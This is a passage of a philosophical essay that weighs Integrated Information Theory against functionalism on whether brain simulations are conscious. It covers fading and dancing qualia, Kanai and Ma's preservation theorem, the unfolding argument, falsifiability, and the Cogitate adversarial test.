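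Small errors can still have large consequences, because the theory repeatedly selects the set, grain or state with the highest value. In the macro example, moving p from just below 0.096 to just above it transfers the experience from two micro units to one macro unit. In the six-unit network, a slight drop in K near 0.775 turns one complex into several. A tolerance that is strict enough for one system could therefore be far too loose for another near such a threshold.

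Mayner and colleagues set no tolerance, and the literature on IIT doesn't seem to contain an agreed one. Albantakis and Tononi write that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it met all the postulates and had a causal structure "very similar" to that of a natural brain, but they don't specify how similar. Setting a tolerance would require a measure of distance between cause-effect structures and a reason to draw the line at a particular distance. The smallest difference a person can notice would be a natural choice, but we learn what people notice from what they say and do, and a functionally equivalent simulator would say and do the same things however far its structure was from the original's.

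## Why do functionalists hold that a good enough simulation shares the experience?

Functionalists find an argument in the fact that a functionally equivalent simulator would say and do the same things as its simuland. Suppose someone's experience changed while everything they said and judged about it stayed the same. They would be badly wrong about their own mind, without being confused or inattentive. Functionalists find this much harder to believe than that the experience stayed the same too. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, sets out the best-known version of the argument. (Qualia are the ways experiences feel, such as the redness of red.)

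### What the two systems have to share

Chalmers does not claim that matching outputs are enough. He defends a principle of organizational invariance, on which any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has the same kind of experience. To specify a functional organization, one states

- how many components the system has,
- how many states each component can be in, and
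- how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the present states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the components.

A description of a system's functional organization can ignore what the components are made of, but it must be fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers expects the level of neurons to be fine enough for a brain. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organization and are in corresponding states. Without the second condition, a sleeping twin would count as an isomorph of someone who is awake.

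In his papers on implementing computations, Chalmers calls this pattern of interaction a system's causal topology and describes it with an abstract machine, the combinatorial-state automaton. An ordinary finite automaton treats the state of the whole system as a single item, so the three tollbooth circuits all implement the same one, a loop of eight states. The state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list with one entry for each component, and its rules determine each entry from the previous list and the input. To implement it, a physical system needs a separate part for each entry, and the parts must follow the rules from any state they could start in. The binary counter and the shift register implement different combinatorial-state automata, because no unit in the register does the job of the counter's unit A. So Chalmers agrees with IIT's proponents that two systems can do the same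 thing and still differ in a way that matters.

However, the rules only require that one component's state depend on another's, and leave open how the influence travels. In the 117-unit computer, the next state of Q′ depends on P′ as the rules for PQRS require, though only through shared circuitry. If we count eight ticks as one step, the four data registers seem to implement the same combinatorial-state automaton as PQRS.

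Chalmers also imagines replacing each neuron with a person who does its job by radio. The people gradually take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work. He thinks the same arguments suggest that the system has experiences if the causal organization survives, "even if it is only among a system of marks on paper", though the person doing the work does not have those experiences. This case is very close to a computer simulation in which one processor updates the stored states of many neurons in turn.

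### Replacing the neurons one at a time

The fading qualia argument is meant to show that a functional isomorph of a conscious person is itself conscious. Its steps are:

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person has no experience.
2. We can turn the person into the isomorph by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. The functional organization stays the same at every step.
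3. Along the way, experience must either disappear at a single step or fade over many steps.
4. If it disappears at a single step, exchanging one neuron for a chip could switch a whole field of experience on and off. This is very unlikely.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series is rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything they are experiencing. This is also very unlikely.
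6. So the isomorph very probably has experience.

Chalmers illustrates the fifth step with Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a pale pink. He complains about the noise and his headache, but he hears only a distant rumble and feels only a slight twinge. He can still tell similar shades of red apart, although they all look the same to him.

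The philosopher John Searle suggested that such a person would notice the loss. They would try to cry out that they were going blind, but would hear their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that Joe could not form this horrified belief, because beliefs have to show up in some process in the brain, and Joe's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway. Chalmers adds that Joe differs from blind patients who insist that they can see, because their capacity to form beliefs is damaged and his is not.

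The conclusion concerns what the laws of nature allow, and Chalmers accepts that isomorphs without experience may be logically possible. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle would also be true if natural law allowed no conscious systems except those made of neurons and similar cells. If silicon couldn't do a neuron's job, there would be no silicon isomorphs, and the principle would have no implications for silicon. Applying the principle to computers therefore also requires assuming that they can reproduce the organization.

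### Switching between two circuits

The fading qualia argument leaves open whether the isomorph sees blue where the original person sees red. The people in between might see intermediate colours without being seriously wrong about anything, so Chalmers adds the dancing qualia argument.

Suppose the person does see red and the isomorph blue. Take the brains in the series that are 10% silicon, 20%, 30% and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so two neighbours in this series must have noticeably different experiences, although at most a tenth of the brain differs between them. We build the silicon version of that tenth into the first neighbour as a backup circuit, with a switch. Flipping the switch gives this person the second neighbour's experience, so the apple on the desk changes colour for them, say from red to blue. But the functional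 organization is the same either way, so the person doesn't startle, pause or remark on anything, and doesn't notice the change however often we flip the switch.

Chalmers finds this even less plausible than Joe's case, because the change is large and immediate and the person is paying full attention. He adds that the molecules in our own neurons change constantly. If such changes could alter experience without our noticing, the colours we experience might be shifting now.

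Chalmers acknowledges some gaps in the argument. It doesn't rule out differences that are too slight to notice, differences outside the person's attention, or differences that depend on a system's history. It also doesn't apply directly to an isomorph that runs much faster or slower than the brain, as a simulation may well do, because its circuits wouldn't work as replacement parts for the brain. Chalmers would run the experiment on a version adjusted to the right speed. That leaves only the possibility that speed itself changes experience, which he regards as arbitrary.

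A more serious objection is that the setup guarantees the person won't notice. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that it isn't absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience when exactly the same signals reach the front of the brain before and after the switch. This seems right for the case he describes. If introspection is a process in the brain that works on signals from other regions, identical signals will produce identical judgments whether or not the experience has changed. Chalmers says there is no point in doing the experiment, since we know that the person would report a constant red. The report therefore can't support Chalmers's conclusion, which has to rest on the general principle that rational, attentive people notice large changes in their experience. The evidence for that principle comes from ordinary brains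 with no replaced parts.

### What IIT implies about the replacement

Whether IIT conflicts with these arguments depends on what replaces the neurons. Chalmers imagines a separate chip for each one. If every chip were a legitimate macro unit with the same transition probabilities as the neuron it replaced, IIT would assign the half-silicon brain the same cause-effect structure, and therefore the same experience, as the original.

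In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan changes the procedure to make the conflict unavoidable. Tiny devices send each neuron's input signals to an external computer and pass on the output it returns. Once the computer is simulating two connected neurons, it also simulates the connection between them, so the devices gradually become redundant. Eventually, the whole brain runs as software on a conventional computer.

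Shanahan is only partly right that IIT's proponents are committed to gradual fading here. His reason is that integrated information would decline with each neuron moved. If the external computer is fragmented in the way the 117-unit computer is, each neuron that moves into it takes its distinctions out of the complex, which is a kind of fading. But the exclusion rule can also produce sudden changes. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, predict that if the 200 million fibres connecting the two halves of the brain became steadily less effective, at some point a minimal further change would split one experience into two.

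We can see how this happens with two units that each copy their partner with probability w and otherwise keep their own state, independently of each other. At w = 1 they are the swap pair, and at w = 0 the self-copying pair. When both units are on, the formulas of IIT 4.0 give:

| w | φs of the pair | φs of each unit alone | Complexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | one |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.32 | one |
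| 0.39 | 0.424 | 0.421 | one |
| 0.38 | 0.413 | 0.431 | two |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | two |

Both units stay on at every value of w, so an observer would see no difference. The φs values hardly change between 0.39 and 0.38, but one experience becomes two. (The systems in the table are not functional isomorphs, because their transition probabilities from other states differ. Under the 2025 revision, every φs in the table would be 0, since two units that are both on are certain to stay on.)

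Chalmers argues that continuous laws can't combine to produce a discontinuity, so a sudden disappearance of experience would need a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature. The exclusion rule provides one, because the set with the highest φs can change abruptly even though φs varies smoothly. One can calculate where the change happens, so its location isn't arbitrary, which answers part of his complaint. But this reply works only for someone who accepts the exclusion rule.

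The person's reports would not reveal when the experience changed, because the remaining neurons would receive the same signals from the computer that they used to receive from their neighbours. They would go through the same states, and the person would say the same things. According to IIT, someone whose colour areas had moved to the computer might experience no colour at all and still describe the uniforms correctly. IIT's proponents therefore have to accept that people like Joe are possible. They can reply that we have found people reliable about their own experience only when the brain had both its usual function and its usual cause-effect structure. This reply is consistent, but it requires them to give up a principle that most of us rely on when we trust our own judgments.

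### Twin Tononi

Shanahan presses this point by imagining that Tononi undergoes the whole procedure without knowing it. The result, Twin Tononi, still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan showing that his neurons are inactive and that software produces everything he says. He can doubt the scan, give up his claim to be conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection, because the twin was as certain that he was conscious as the original Tononi is. To defend IIT, the original Tononi would have to say that his twin is wrong about being conscious.

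Shanahan then supposes that the procedure is reversible. Someone turns Tononi into his twin, tortures the twin, and restores the biological brain along with its memories. Tononi could reply that he only seems to remember pain, and complain about having the memory. So Shanahan imagines a new offer. Tononi will receive $10,000 to go through it again, but this time the experimenters will erase the memory before they restore his brain. If IIT is true, Tononi would get the money without anyone suffering significantly. Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept.

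He is probably right about that, but the refusal is weak evidence against IIT. Someone who is 95% confident in the theory would still see a 5% chance of being tortured in exchange for $10,000, so it would be sensible to decline.

His point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. Tononi claims to be certain that he is conscious, but he hasn't based this on measuring his own Φ. Shanahan describes a system that calculates the Φ of any system, including itself, and reports that it is conscious if its own value is high. If we replaced its parts with equivalent digital ones, it would correctly report that it was no longer conscious. Human brains don't work like this, because Tononi and his twin reach the same verdict through matching chains of causes, and the level of Φ doesn't affect the verdict in either chain.

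The difficulty also affects IIT's starting point, since the theory derives its postulates from properties that people find in their own experience. Twin Tononi would list the same axioms and find them just as obvious. A defender can say that the evidence for the axioms is the experience itself, which the twin lacks, and not the act of listing them, but the twin would say that too. Shanahan recommends keeping integrated information as a useful measure, dropping the metaphysical claims, and waiting until we meet human-level AI before deciding how to regard it. He doesn't conclude that IIT is false or that functionalism is true.

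### The simulated star

Tononi and Koch consider a computer that simulates a brain down to the biophysics of its neurons and synapses. They grant that it would reproduce all the functional roles within the brain and the behaviour, but deny that it would have the brain's experience. In their view, consciousness requires real cause-effect power, like the power of mass to bend space-time. A computer that simulates a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself as the star would, so a computer that simulates a conscious brain shouldn't be conscious.

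A functionalist can reply that the computer is a physical system with real causes of its own. When a simulated neuron fires, charges in the machine change and cause other charges to change. Tononi and Koch concede that the computer is "just as real as the brain", and that finding out what it experiences requires analysing its actual components.

The analogy shows that simulating a property doesn't always produce it, which functionalists accept. But some properties do carry over. For example, a computer that simulates another computer sorting a list ends up with a sorted list. Functionalists think experience is like sorting in this respect, while Tononi and Koch think it is like mass, so the analogy assumes what is in dispute. The calculation for the 117-unit computer is a better argument because it is based on the machine's real causes and shows a definite difference from PQRS.

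### Kanai and Ma's stricter functionalism

Kanai and Ma respond to that calculation with a stricter account of what a simulator must share with its simuland. Their view, intrinsic computational functionalism, is that consciousness depends on computations a system performs because of its own causal organization, regardless of how an observer labels its states.

In earlier work, they identified a system's states by their outputs alone. Let b(x, w) be the output of a system that starts in state x and receives the input sequence w. Two states x and y counted as the same functional state if b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every w. Any two systems with the same input-output behaviour then have the same functional structure once we merge equivalent states. The four-state and eight-state pulse devices from the start of our comparison would count as the same, and so would an enormous table that stored the right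 output for every history of inputs.

Kanai and Ma now concede that this is too weak, because it ignores the mechanisms that many theories consider important. Their new definition adds interventions on the inside of the system and readouts of its internal parts. For a state x, an intervention a, a future sequence of inputs ω and a set of parts J, the role of x is

ρ(x)(a, ω, J) = the states that J goes through from then on.

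Two states are the same only if their roles agree for every admissible a, ω and J. Interventions and readouts are admissible if they belong to the system's own physical organization.

A system with two binary variables, x and y, and an input u illustrates the difference. At each step, x takes the previous value of y, and y turns on if exactly one of x and u was on. The output is x. If the input is always off, x and y exchange values at each step, so the system is the swap pair.

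| Candidate | Outputs | Responses to internal interventions |
|---|---|---|
| two registers that update each other by the same rules | match | match |
| feed-forward circuit with new units for every time step | match up to a fixed length | differ, since no single part plays the role of y throughout |
| table of outputs for every input history | match | differ, since no part of the table need correspond to x or y |
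| recording of one run | match on that run only | differ |

IIT 4.0 implies the same conclusion about the two registers if each acts directly on the other, because they would then have the same cause-effect structure as the swap pair when the input is off.

### The preservation theorem

Kanai and Ma define a relation called intrinsic causal-computational realization (ICCR), which holds between a simulator M and a simuland B. We first have to group each system's physical states into larger states that belong to the system itself. This grouping, an intrinsic partition, has to meet five conditions:

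- Physical processes inside the system produce the transitions between the grouped states.
- Interventions change those transitions in lawful ways.
- The structure stays the same if we rename the variables.
- The causal role of each grouped state determines what it is, without any interpretation by an observer.
- The present grouped state, the intervention and the inputs together determine the next grouped state.

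M realizes B if there is a one-to-one correspondence h between their grouped states, and likewise between their inputs, interventions and readouts, that preserves what follows from what. If Δ gives the next state,

h(Δ_B(s, a, ω)) = Δ_M(h(s), h(a), h(ω)).

The responses of all internal readouts must correspond in the same way. M must also physically carry out the transitions and include counterparts of any bodily or environmental variables that belong to B's organization.

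The theorem assumes that some property Q, such as having a certain experience, depends only on this intrinsic causal-computational structure. Under this assumption, if M realizes B, Q is the same in both. By the definition of ICCR, the two structures are isomorphic, which means they differ only in their labels. By assumption, Q is the same for isomorphic structures, so it is the same for M and B.

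Kanai and Ma admit that the theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions. To reject its conclusion, an opponent has to reject the assumption about Q or name a relevant structure that the simulator lacks. Pointing out that it is a simulation isn't enough. This is a fair demand, but IIT's proponents have already met it by naming the cause-effect structure and calculating that the computer lacks it.

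The theorem covers deterministic systems with finitely many states and discrete time steps. For approximate copies, Kanai and Ma assume that the difference in experience is at most a constant L times the difference in structure, so a small enough structural error changes the experience only slightly. If IIT is true, this assumption fails near a threshold like the one for w above, where an arbitrarily small change turns one experience into two. A functionalist who relies on the approximate result therefore needs a reason to reject such thresholds.

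### Their answer to the 117-unit computer

Kanai and Ma make two objections to the study by Findlay and colleagues. First, they say that treating hardware elements as the units imposes an outside standpoint on the machine. Its own units might be combinations of elements, even mixtures of many hardware variables. Second, they reject the assumption, called exclusion, that a system can be conscious at only one grain. If exclusion is false, a simulation might support experience at its own coarse grain whatever happens at the grain of transistors. They don't claim to have shown that exclusion is false, only that the conclusion about simulations depends on it.

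The first objection is partly out of date, since IIT now allows groups of gates as units. But IIT's ban on shared parts excludes most mixtures of the kind Kanai and Ma have in mind, so they do disagree with IIT on this point.

The second objection isn't enough by itself. In the three-tick machine that simulates the swap pair, the registers failed before any comparison between grains, because no grouping gave two separate units that were both irreducible within. Even if many grains could be conscious at once, the registers wouldn't qualify unless one also relaxed the rules for macro units.

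Kanai and Ma have no comparable rule for choosing a grain. Their five conditions may allow several partitions of one system and don't determine which one matters for consciousness. They suggest that a future version could choose the grain with the most integrated information, or use some other measure of causal power. As they say, this gap doesn't affect the theorem, which applies once a grain is fixed, but it does affect what we can conclude about any actual computer.

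We can see this by applying their definition to the three-tick machine, a case they don't discuss. If we read its two data registers once every three ticks, they change and respond to interventions as the swap pair does, so at this grain the machine seems to realize the swap pair. At the grain of single ticks, it doesn't, because the temporary register T and the counter give it many more states. Changing T halfway through a step also has no counterpart in the swap pair. To get a match, we have to declare that intervention inadmissible, although T is as much a part of the machine's physical organization as the data registers are.

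A similar question arises for stored tables. Kanai and Ma don't count spare machinery that is idle during the actual run, even if it would have responded correctly in other circumstances. The 117-unit computer never reads the table row for a state its simulation never reaches, but without that row it would respond wrongly if someone put it in that state. Kanai and Ma could reply that the registers and the multiplexer carry the organization, since these are active at every step. It is unclear from the definition whether that is enough, and they explicitly leave open whether stored-program computers satisfy ICCR.

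### Does organization count if it runs through shared hardware?

Chalmers, Kanai and Ma, and IIT's proponents all require real causes for consciousness, which they identify by intervention, and none of them thinks that a recording of a brain would be conscious. They disagree about systems whose components influence one another only through shared hardware that works in timed steps.

Chalmers requires only that each component's next state depend on the others in the right way, and either a synapse or a shared processor can produce this dependence. IIT's proponents require the components to have causal power over one another that we can't attribute to something else. If one circuit computes the state of every simulated neuron, they think that counting a separate interaction for each pair of neurons counts the same physical causes many times. Kanai and Ma are closer to Chalmers, but they can't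 say whether a given computer qualifies until they have a rule for choosing the grain.

The replacement arguments don't resolve this disagreement. If we move a tenth of someone's brain to a shared processor, both sides expect the person's reports to stay the same. Functionalists find an unnoticed change in experience too implausible to accept, while IIT's proponents accept it because it follows from a theory they hold on other grounds.

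The disagreement is clearest in Chalmers's example of one person who records the states of a whole brain's neurons on paper. If someone alters a mark, the later marks change as the states of the neurons would have changed. A functionalist can say that this dependence is all the causal organization that experience needs. On IIT's account, the marks affect one another only through the person who reads and rewrites them, and that person's brain presumably contains a complex with far more integrated information than any system that includes the paper.

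## Can a difference in experience be tested if behaviour is the same?

Functionalists and IIT's proponents can't settle their dispute by questioning a simulator, because both sides expect it to give the same answers as its simuland. Some critics argue that this makes IIT either false or untestable. They say that if two systems respond identically in every experiment, no experiment could support a theory that attributes different experiences to them.

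### The unfolding argument

In a feed-forward network, signals run only from the inputs towards the outputs. In a recurrent network, they can also return to units they have already affected. According to IIT, a strictly feed-forward network has a φs of 0 and is never conscious as a whole. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) relies on theorems showing that both kinds of network, given enough units, can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. So for anything a recurrent network does, some feed-forward network does it too. The paper calls converting a recurrent network into its feed-forward equivalent "unfolding".

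We unfold the swap pair by using a new pair of units for every tick. Each new pair copies the previous pair's states and swaps them. After ten ticks, the latest pair is in the state that A and B would have reached, but no unit has influenced itself or any earlier unit.

The argument has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in the study of consciousness these depend on what people report.
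2. For any recurrent system, there are feed-forward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse also holds.
3. No experiment that relies on physical measurements can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't treat brain activity as an indicator of consciousness from the start, because they are still trying to find out how the two are connected.

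Doerig and colleagues pose a dilemma for every theory that makes consciousness depend on how a system's parts interact. The theory's proponents must either accept that the unfolded network is conscious, which contradicts the theory, or deny it, which no experimental result can support. Doerig and colleagues conclude that a theory defended by this denial is no longer science. The dilemma also applies to recurrent processing theory, which holds that we see something consciously only when signals return from later visual areas to earlier ones.

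In the main example, surgeons replace the parts of a person's brain that process sound with a feed-forward implant. The implant receives and sends the same nerve signals as the parts it replaced, so the rest of the brain works as before. The person still says that the rain sounds like music. This resembles the gradual replacement of neurons, except that the implant is designed to change the causal structure.

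Premise 3 is meant to cover experiments on the brain as well as ordinary behaviour, and Doerig and colleagues count a magnetic pulse or an electrode's current as one more input. This is harder to defend than it looks, because disturbing one neuron for a second corresponds to disturbing a different unit of the unfolded network at every time step. The two systems match under stimulation only if someone builds these extra inputs into the unfolded network.

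A system's Φ can also be raised without changing the function it computes. Suppose a feed-forward network computes a function F. We can insert a recurrent device that transforms the signals by some reversible function g, followed by feed-forward circuitry that applies the inverse of g. The network still computes F, but it now contains a complex with as high a Φ as we like. Doerig and colleagues add that one could choose the device so that, according to IIT, the system smells ham while it reports seeing a cat. If IIT is true, a computer running a simulation could be modified in the same way to have a rich experience unrelated to its program.

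Doerig and colleagues think functionalist theories escape the argument, because unfolding preserves function. One such theory is global workspace theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when a central network makes it available to many other processes. They sketch a feed-forward version in which each layer of the workspace copies its contents to the next and other networks can read any layer.

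### Feed-forward systems no larger than the originals

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so an unfolded version with one unit per neuron per millisecond would need more than a billion billion units for a single day. Doerig and colleagues accept that brains are recurrent because recurrence saves space and energy, and they suspect that awake brains have a high Φ for the same reason. A defender of IIT might then hope that Φ at least tracks something useful, such as doing more with fewer parts.

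Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, removed that difference by building feed-forward systems with the same number of states as the originals. (A philosophical zombie behaves like a conscious being but has no experience.) Their method is based on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, by which any machine with finitely many states can be built as a cascade of simpler machines, each depending only on itself and on earlier ones.

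The smallest example has two units, A and B. A turns on if both units were on at the previous step, and B turns on if either was, so each depends on the other. This feedback can be removed by dividing the system's states into two equal groups, such that all the states in a group lead to the same group. Here, states in which A and B agree lead only to states in which they agree, and states in which they differ lead only to states in which they differ. The first unit of the new system records whether A and B agree, so it never needs to change. The second distinguishes the states within each group, and it turns on if either of the new units was on.

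| Feedback pair: state | Next state | One-way pair: matching state | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |

With three units, the states have to split into halves and then into quarters. Hanson and Walker did this for a network of two XNOR gates, which turn on when their inputs agree, and one XOR gate. In the feed-forward version, the first unit flips at every step, the second keeps its state, and the third copies the second.

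Their later paper, *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, applies the method to two tollbooth circuits that could be built on a table top. Both count eight coins with three flip-flops, which are clocked one-bit memories. For the first, Hanson and Walker assigned binary labels to the eight counts at random, which produced a circuit with feedback. For the second, they used the labels of the binary counter described earlier, in which influence runs only one way.

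| System | Units in each version | Φ with feedback | Φ without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND and OR gates | 2 | above 0 in all states | 0 |
| two XNOR gates and one XOR gate | 3 | above 0 wherever it is defined | 0 |
| tollbooth | 3 | above 0 in all eight states | 0 |

These values belong to the version of IIT before 4.0, and two of the examples change under the newer formulas. The AND and OR pair now has a φs of 0 in every state. In state 11, for instance, B stays on whatever A does, so cutting the signal from A to B makes no difference. The tollbooth with feedback is irreducible in only two of its eight states, 001 and 101. However, units that act on themselves now count as complexes, so the feed-forward tollbooth contains some minimal experiences. These changes don't answer the argument against IIT, which requires only one pair of systems with the same function and different predicted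 experiences. The three counting circuits that Albantakis and colleagues analysed under IIT 4.0 include such a pair.

Hanson and Walker go too far, however, when they write that every system with a Φ above zero has a feed-forward counterpart with a Φ of zero. Suppose all the units are binary and the system runs indefinitely. The first unit in the cascade can only settle into one state or alternate between two, and each later unit can at most double the length of the cycle. The cascade can therefore repeat every 2, 4 or 8 steps, but never every 3. A circuit that counts coins in threes without end needs at least two binary units that influence each other, or a unit with three states. So feedback can't always be eliminated, but it can often be confined to small parts of the machine that look nothing like the original.

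If researchers infer a system's experience from its behaviour or from its sequence of whole-system states, they must infer the same experience for both tollbooths, and IIT is false. If they instead infer it from how the individual bits depend on one another, they are using the same information IIT uses to make its prediction, so the prediction can't fail. Hanson and Walker conclude that a measure of consciousness should give the same value to any two systems with the same state diagram.

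### When predictions and reports vary independently

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem affects almost all current theories of consciousness. They divide the data from an experiment, o, into two parts. The prediction data, such as a brain scan or a wiring diagram, are what the theory uses to predict a set of possible experiences, pred(o). The inference data, such as a spoken report or the press of a button, are what the experimenter uses to infer an experience, inf(o). The theory fails the test if the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones:

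inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

Suppose we can replace the system with another that gives the same report but for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction. Kleiner and Hoel call this a substitution, and unfolding is one example.

1. The reports are the same, so the experimenter infers the same experience for both systems.
2. The two predictions have nothing in common, so the inferred experience can agree with at most one of them.
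3. For at least one system, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

They prove that such a substitution exists for every possible report under two conditions. The theory must make at least two incompatible predictions, as any interesting theory does. The two kinds of data must also be independent, meaning that the internal data can change while the report stays the same. If both conditions hold, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

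Giving up independence creates the opposite problem. If the report completely determines the prediction data, as in a behaviourist theory that equates consciousness with what a system does, no conceivable experiment could find a mismatch between predictions and reports. Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a theory is either already false or unfalsifiable. They think this arguably applies to global workspace theory, if it equates conscious contents with those available for report. So functionalist theories may not avoid the problem as easily as Doerig and colleagues suppose. Kleiner and Hoel hope for a theory in which internal data and reports constrain each other without either fully determining the other, but they know of none.

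Other sciences avoid this problem because they can separately measure the two things a theory connects. A physicist testing a theory of how molecular motion produces temperature can measure the motion and also use a thermometer. An experimenter has no separate instrument for measuring experience, since the physical system produces both the brain scan and the subject's report.

The theorem assumes that the experimenter interprets a report the same way whatever system produces it. Someone could instead trust only human reports. Kleiner and Hoel object that reports and behaviour in other species would then carry no information about consciousness, although researchers study octopuses to get such information. But we can trust reports to different degrees. An octopus has neurons and shares some evolutionary history with us, and an unfolded network may have neither. Their second, stronger objection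 is that stimulation might change the internal data in a human brain without changing the person's reports. Trusting only human reports wouldn't solve that problem.

### Which premise can IIT's defenders deny?

The second premise, that unfolded systems exist, is the hardest to deny. Feed-forward networks match recurrent ones only approximately or for a limited time, but Doerig and colleagues need a system that matches only for the length of an experiment. Their argument also works for a small part of the brain, so it doesn't require an unfolded whole brain, which will never exist.

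Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun challenge the third premise. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about their reply, they think the argument assumes a behaviourist and functionalist outlook. They in effect add "except for consciousness" to its claims, so that two systems with the same input-output function may still differ in consciousness. They also think it fair to use what we know about the inside of a human when we compare a person with a black box that gives the same answers. Most of us would do the same. Someone who learned that a caller's every sentence came from a stored table would change their mind about the caller. This shows that we care about internal structure, but a functionalist could care about it too. It doesn't show that IIT picks out the structure that matters.

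The fourth premise is weaker than it appears. It rules out brain activity as an indicator from the start, but researchers can find a brain measure that reliably matches ordinary people's reports, then apply it where there are no reports. Barrett and colleagues describe how doctors already do this with the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is, to assess patients with brain injuries who may be conscious but can't show it. If we allow such measures, internal data can distinguish a person from an unfolded copy, and the argument fails as stated. However, researchers calibrate the index on human brains, in which function and causal structure change together, so the calibration gives us no basis for choosing between the two when only one of them changes.

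Albantakis disputes the role that the first premise gives to reports, objecting that Doerig and colleagues refuse to count first-person experience as a way to validate reports. A healthy adult who says she sees red can check this against what she sees, but if IIT is right, the substituted system has nothing to check against. Its reports would then not be evidence about experience, and their agreement with the adult's reports would not count against the theory.

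Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that science can access first-person experience only through reports, brain activity and the relations between them. They also argue that if experience can change completely while every report stays the same, experience has no influence on reports, and we have no reason to trust them. But IIT's proponents trust their own reports when they list the theory's axioms, so Herzog and colleagues conclude that accepting IIT leads to rejecting those axioms.

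IIT's proponents can fairly reply that experience does have influence, since they identify it with a structure of causes. This is a weaker reply to the worry about trust, because Twin Tononi would list the same axioms. Albantakis's reply therefore works for conscious people considering their own experience, but it gives nobody else a way to check. Whether that counts as evidence depends on what science is, and the two sides disagree about that.

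### What a comparison of two systems can test

Comparing PQRS with the computer that simulates it is a kind of test, because it could have shown that IIT assigns them the same structure. Tononi and Koch's early guess about digital computers would then have been wrong. Calculations like this can also expose gaps and inconsistencies in the theory. The AND and OR pair is a unified system under one version of IIT but not under the next, so the axioms evidently didn't determine which measure to use. A calculation that gave one system two incompatible structures would be a more serious problem, and the theory would have to change.

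But a comparison can't show whether PQRS actually has the experience that IIT assigns to it. Simulating a person doesn't help, because the simulator would give the same answers as the person. Volunteering for the hearing implant doesn't help either, because the volunteer would report the same sounds whether IIT was true or false.

IIT's proponents therefore have to argue indirectly, by testing the theory on people, whose reports both sides trust, and then extending it to machines on the grounds that it explains the human case better than its rivals. This is legitimate, since we extend other theories beyond the cases we can check. How strongly it supports a verdict on simulators depends on how well IIT explains consciousness in humans, and on whether its successful predictions require the strong form of the theory.

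### Tests on human brains

IIT's main success so far is that the perturbational complexity index differs between conscious and unconscious people. Barrett and colleagues note that global workspace theory arguably predicts this difference too. Doerig and colleagues would also expect it, because on their view integration helps a brain do its work, and an unconscious brain is doing less.

The best-known direct test is an adversarial collaboration, in which proponents of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on what would count against each theory. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025, as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The neuronal version of workspace theory gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while IIT's proponents expect the complex to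 lie mainly at the back. The researchers showed 256 participants clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head, or electrodes inside the skull.

| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what the person sees? | at the back of the cortex | in the prefrontal cortex too | in both, but the prefrontal cortex revealed only some features |
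| How long does the activity last? | as long as the image, at the back | a burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | lasting activity at the back, and generally no second burst |
| Which areas synchronise? | areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | frontal and visual areas, briefly | frontal and early visual areas, with no lasting synchrony at the back |

The results supported IIT on the duration of activity but went against it on synchrony, which is more important to the theory because it concerns how brain areas interact. They supported workspace theory on synchrony between the front and back of the brain, but the second burst of activity it predicted was missing.

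A defender of IIT can correctly reply that synchrony is not integrated information, and that areas could have causal power over one another without synchronising in a way these instruments detect. But this also weakens the support that IIT gets from its successful predictions. Nobody can compute φs for a cortex, so every such prediction depends on extra assumptions about where the complex is and what its activity looks like. None of the three predictions concerned a system with a human's function and a different causal structure, so the experiment would not have been evidence about simulators even if every result had favoured IIT.

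A more distinctive prediction of IIT is that disabling silent neurons within the complex should change the experience, just as fixing a silent unit permanently off changed the structure of the five-unit network described earlier. In 2025, Albantakis said the prediction was being evaluated. However, a person's report can change only if activity changes somewhere. Disabling silent neurons can therefore alter what a person says only if those neurons would otherwise have fired later, perhaps while the person was deciding how to answer. A functionalist could then explain the new report by the lost activity, so even a positive result would be compatible with both views.

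### Aaronson's grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks we don't need experiments to see that something is wrong with IIT. He argued that, according to IIT, a large enough circuit for a standard error-correcting code would be far more conscious than a person. Tononi answered with an essay that accepted this conclusion and extended it to an even simpler case, a flat square grid of XOR gates, and Aaronson responded in *Giulio Tononi and Me*.

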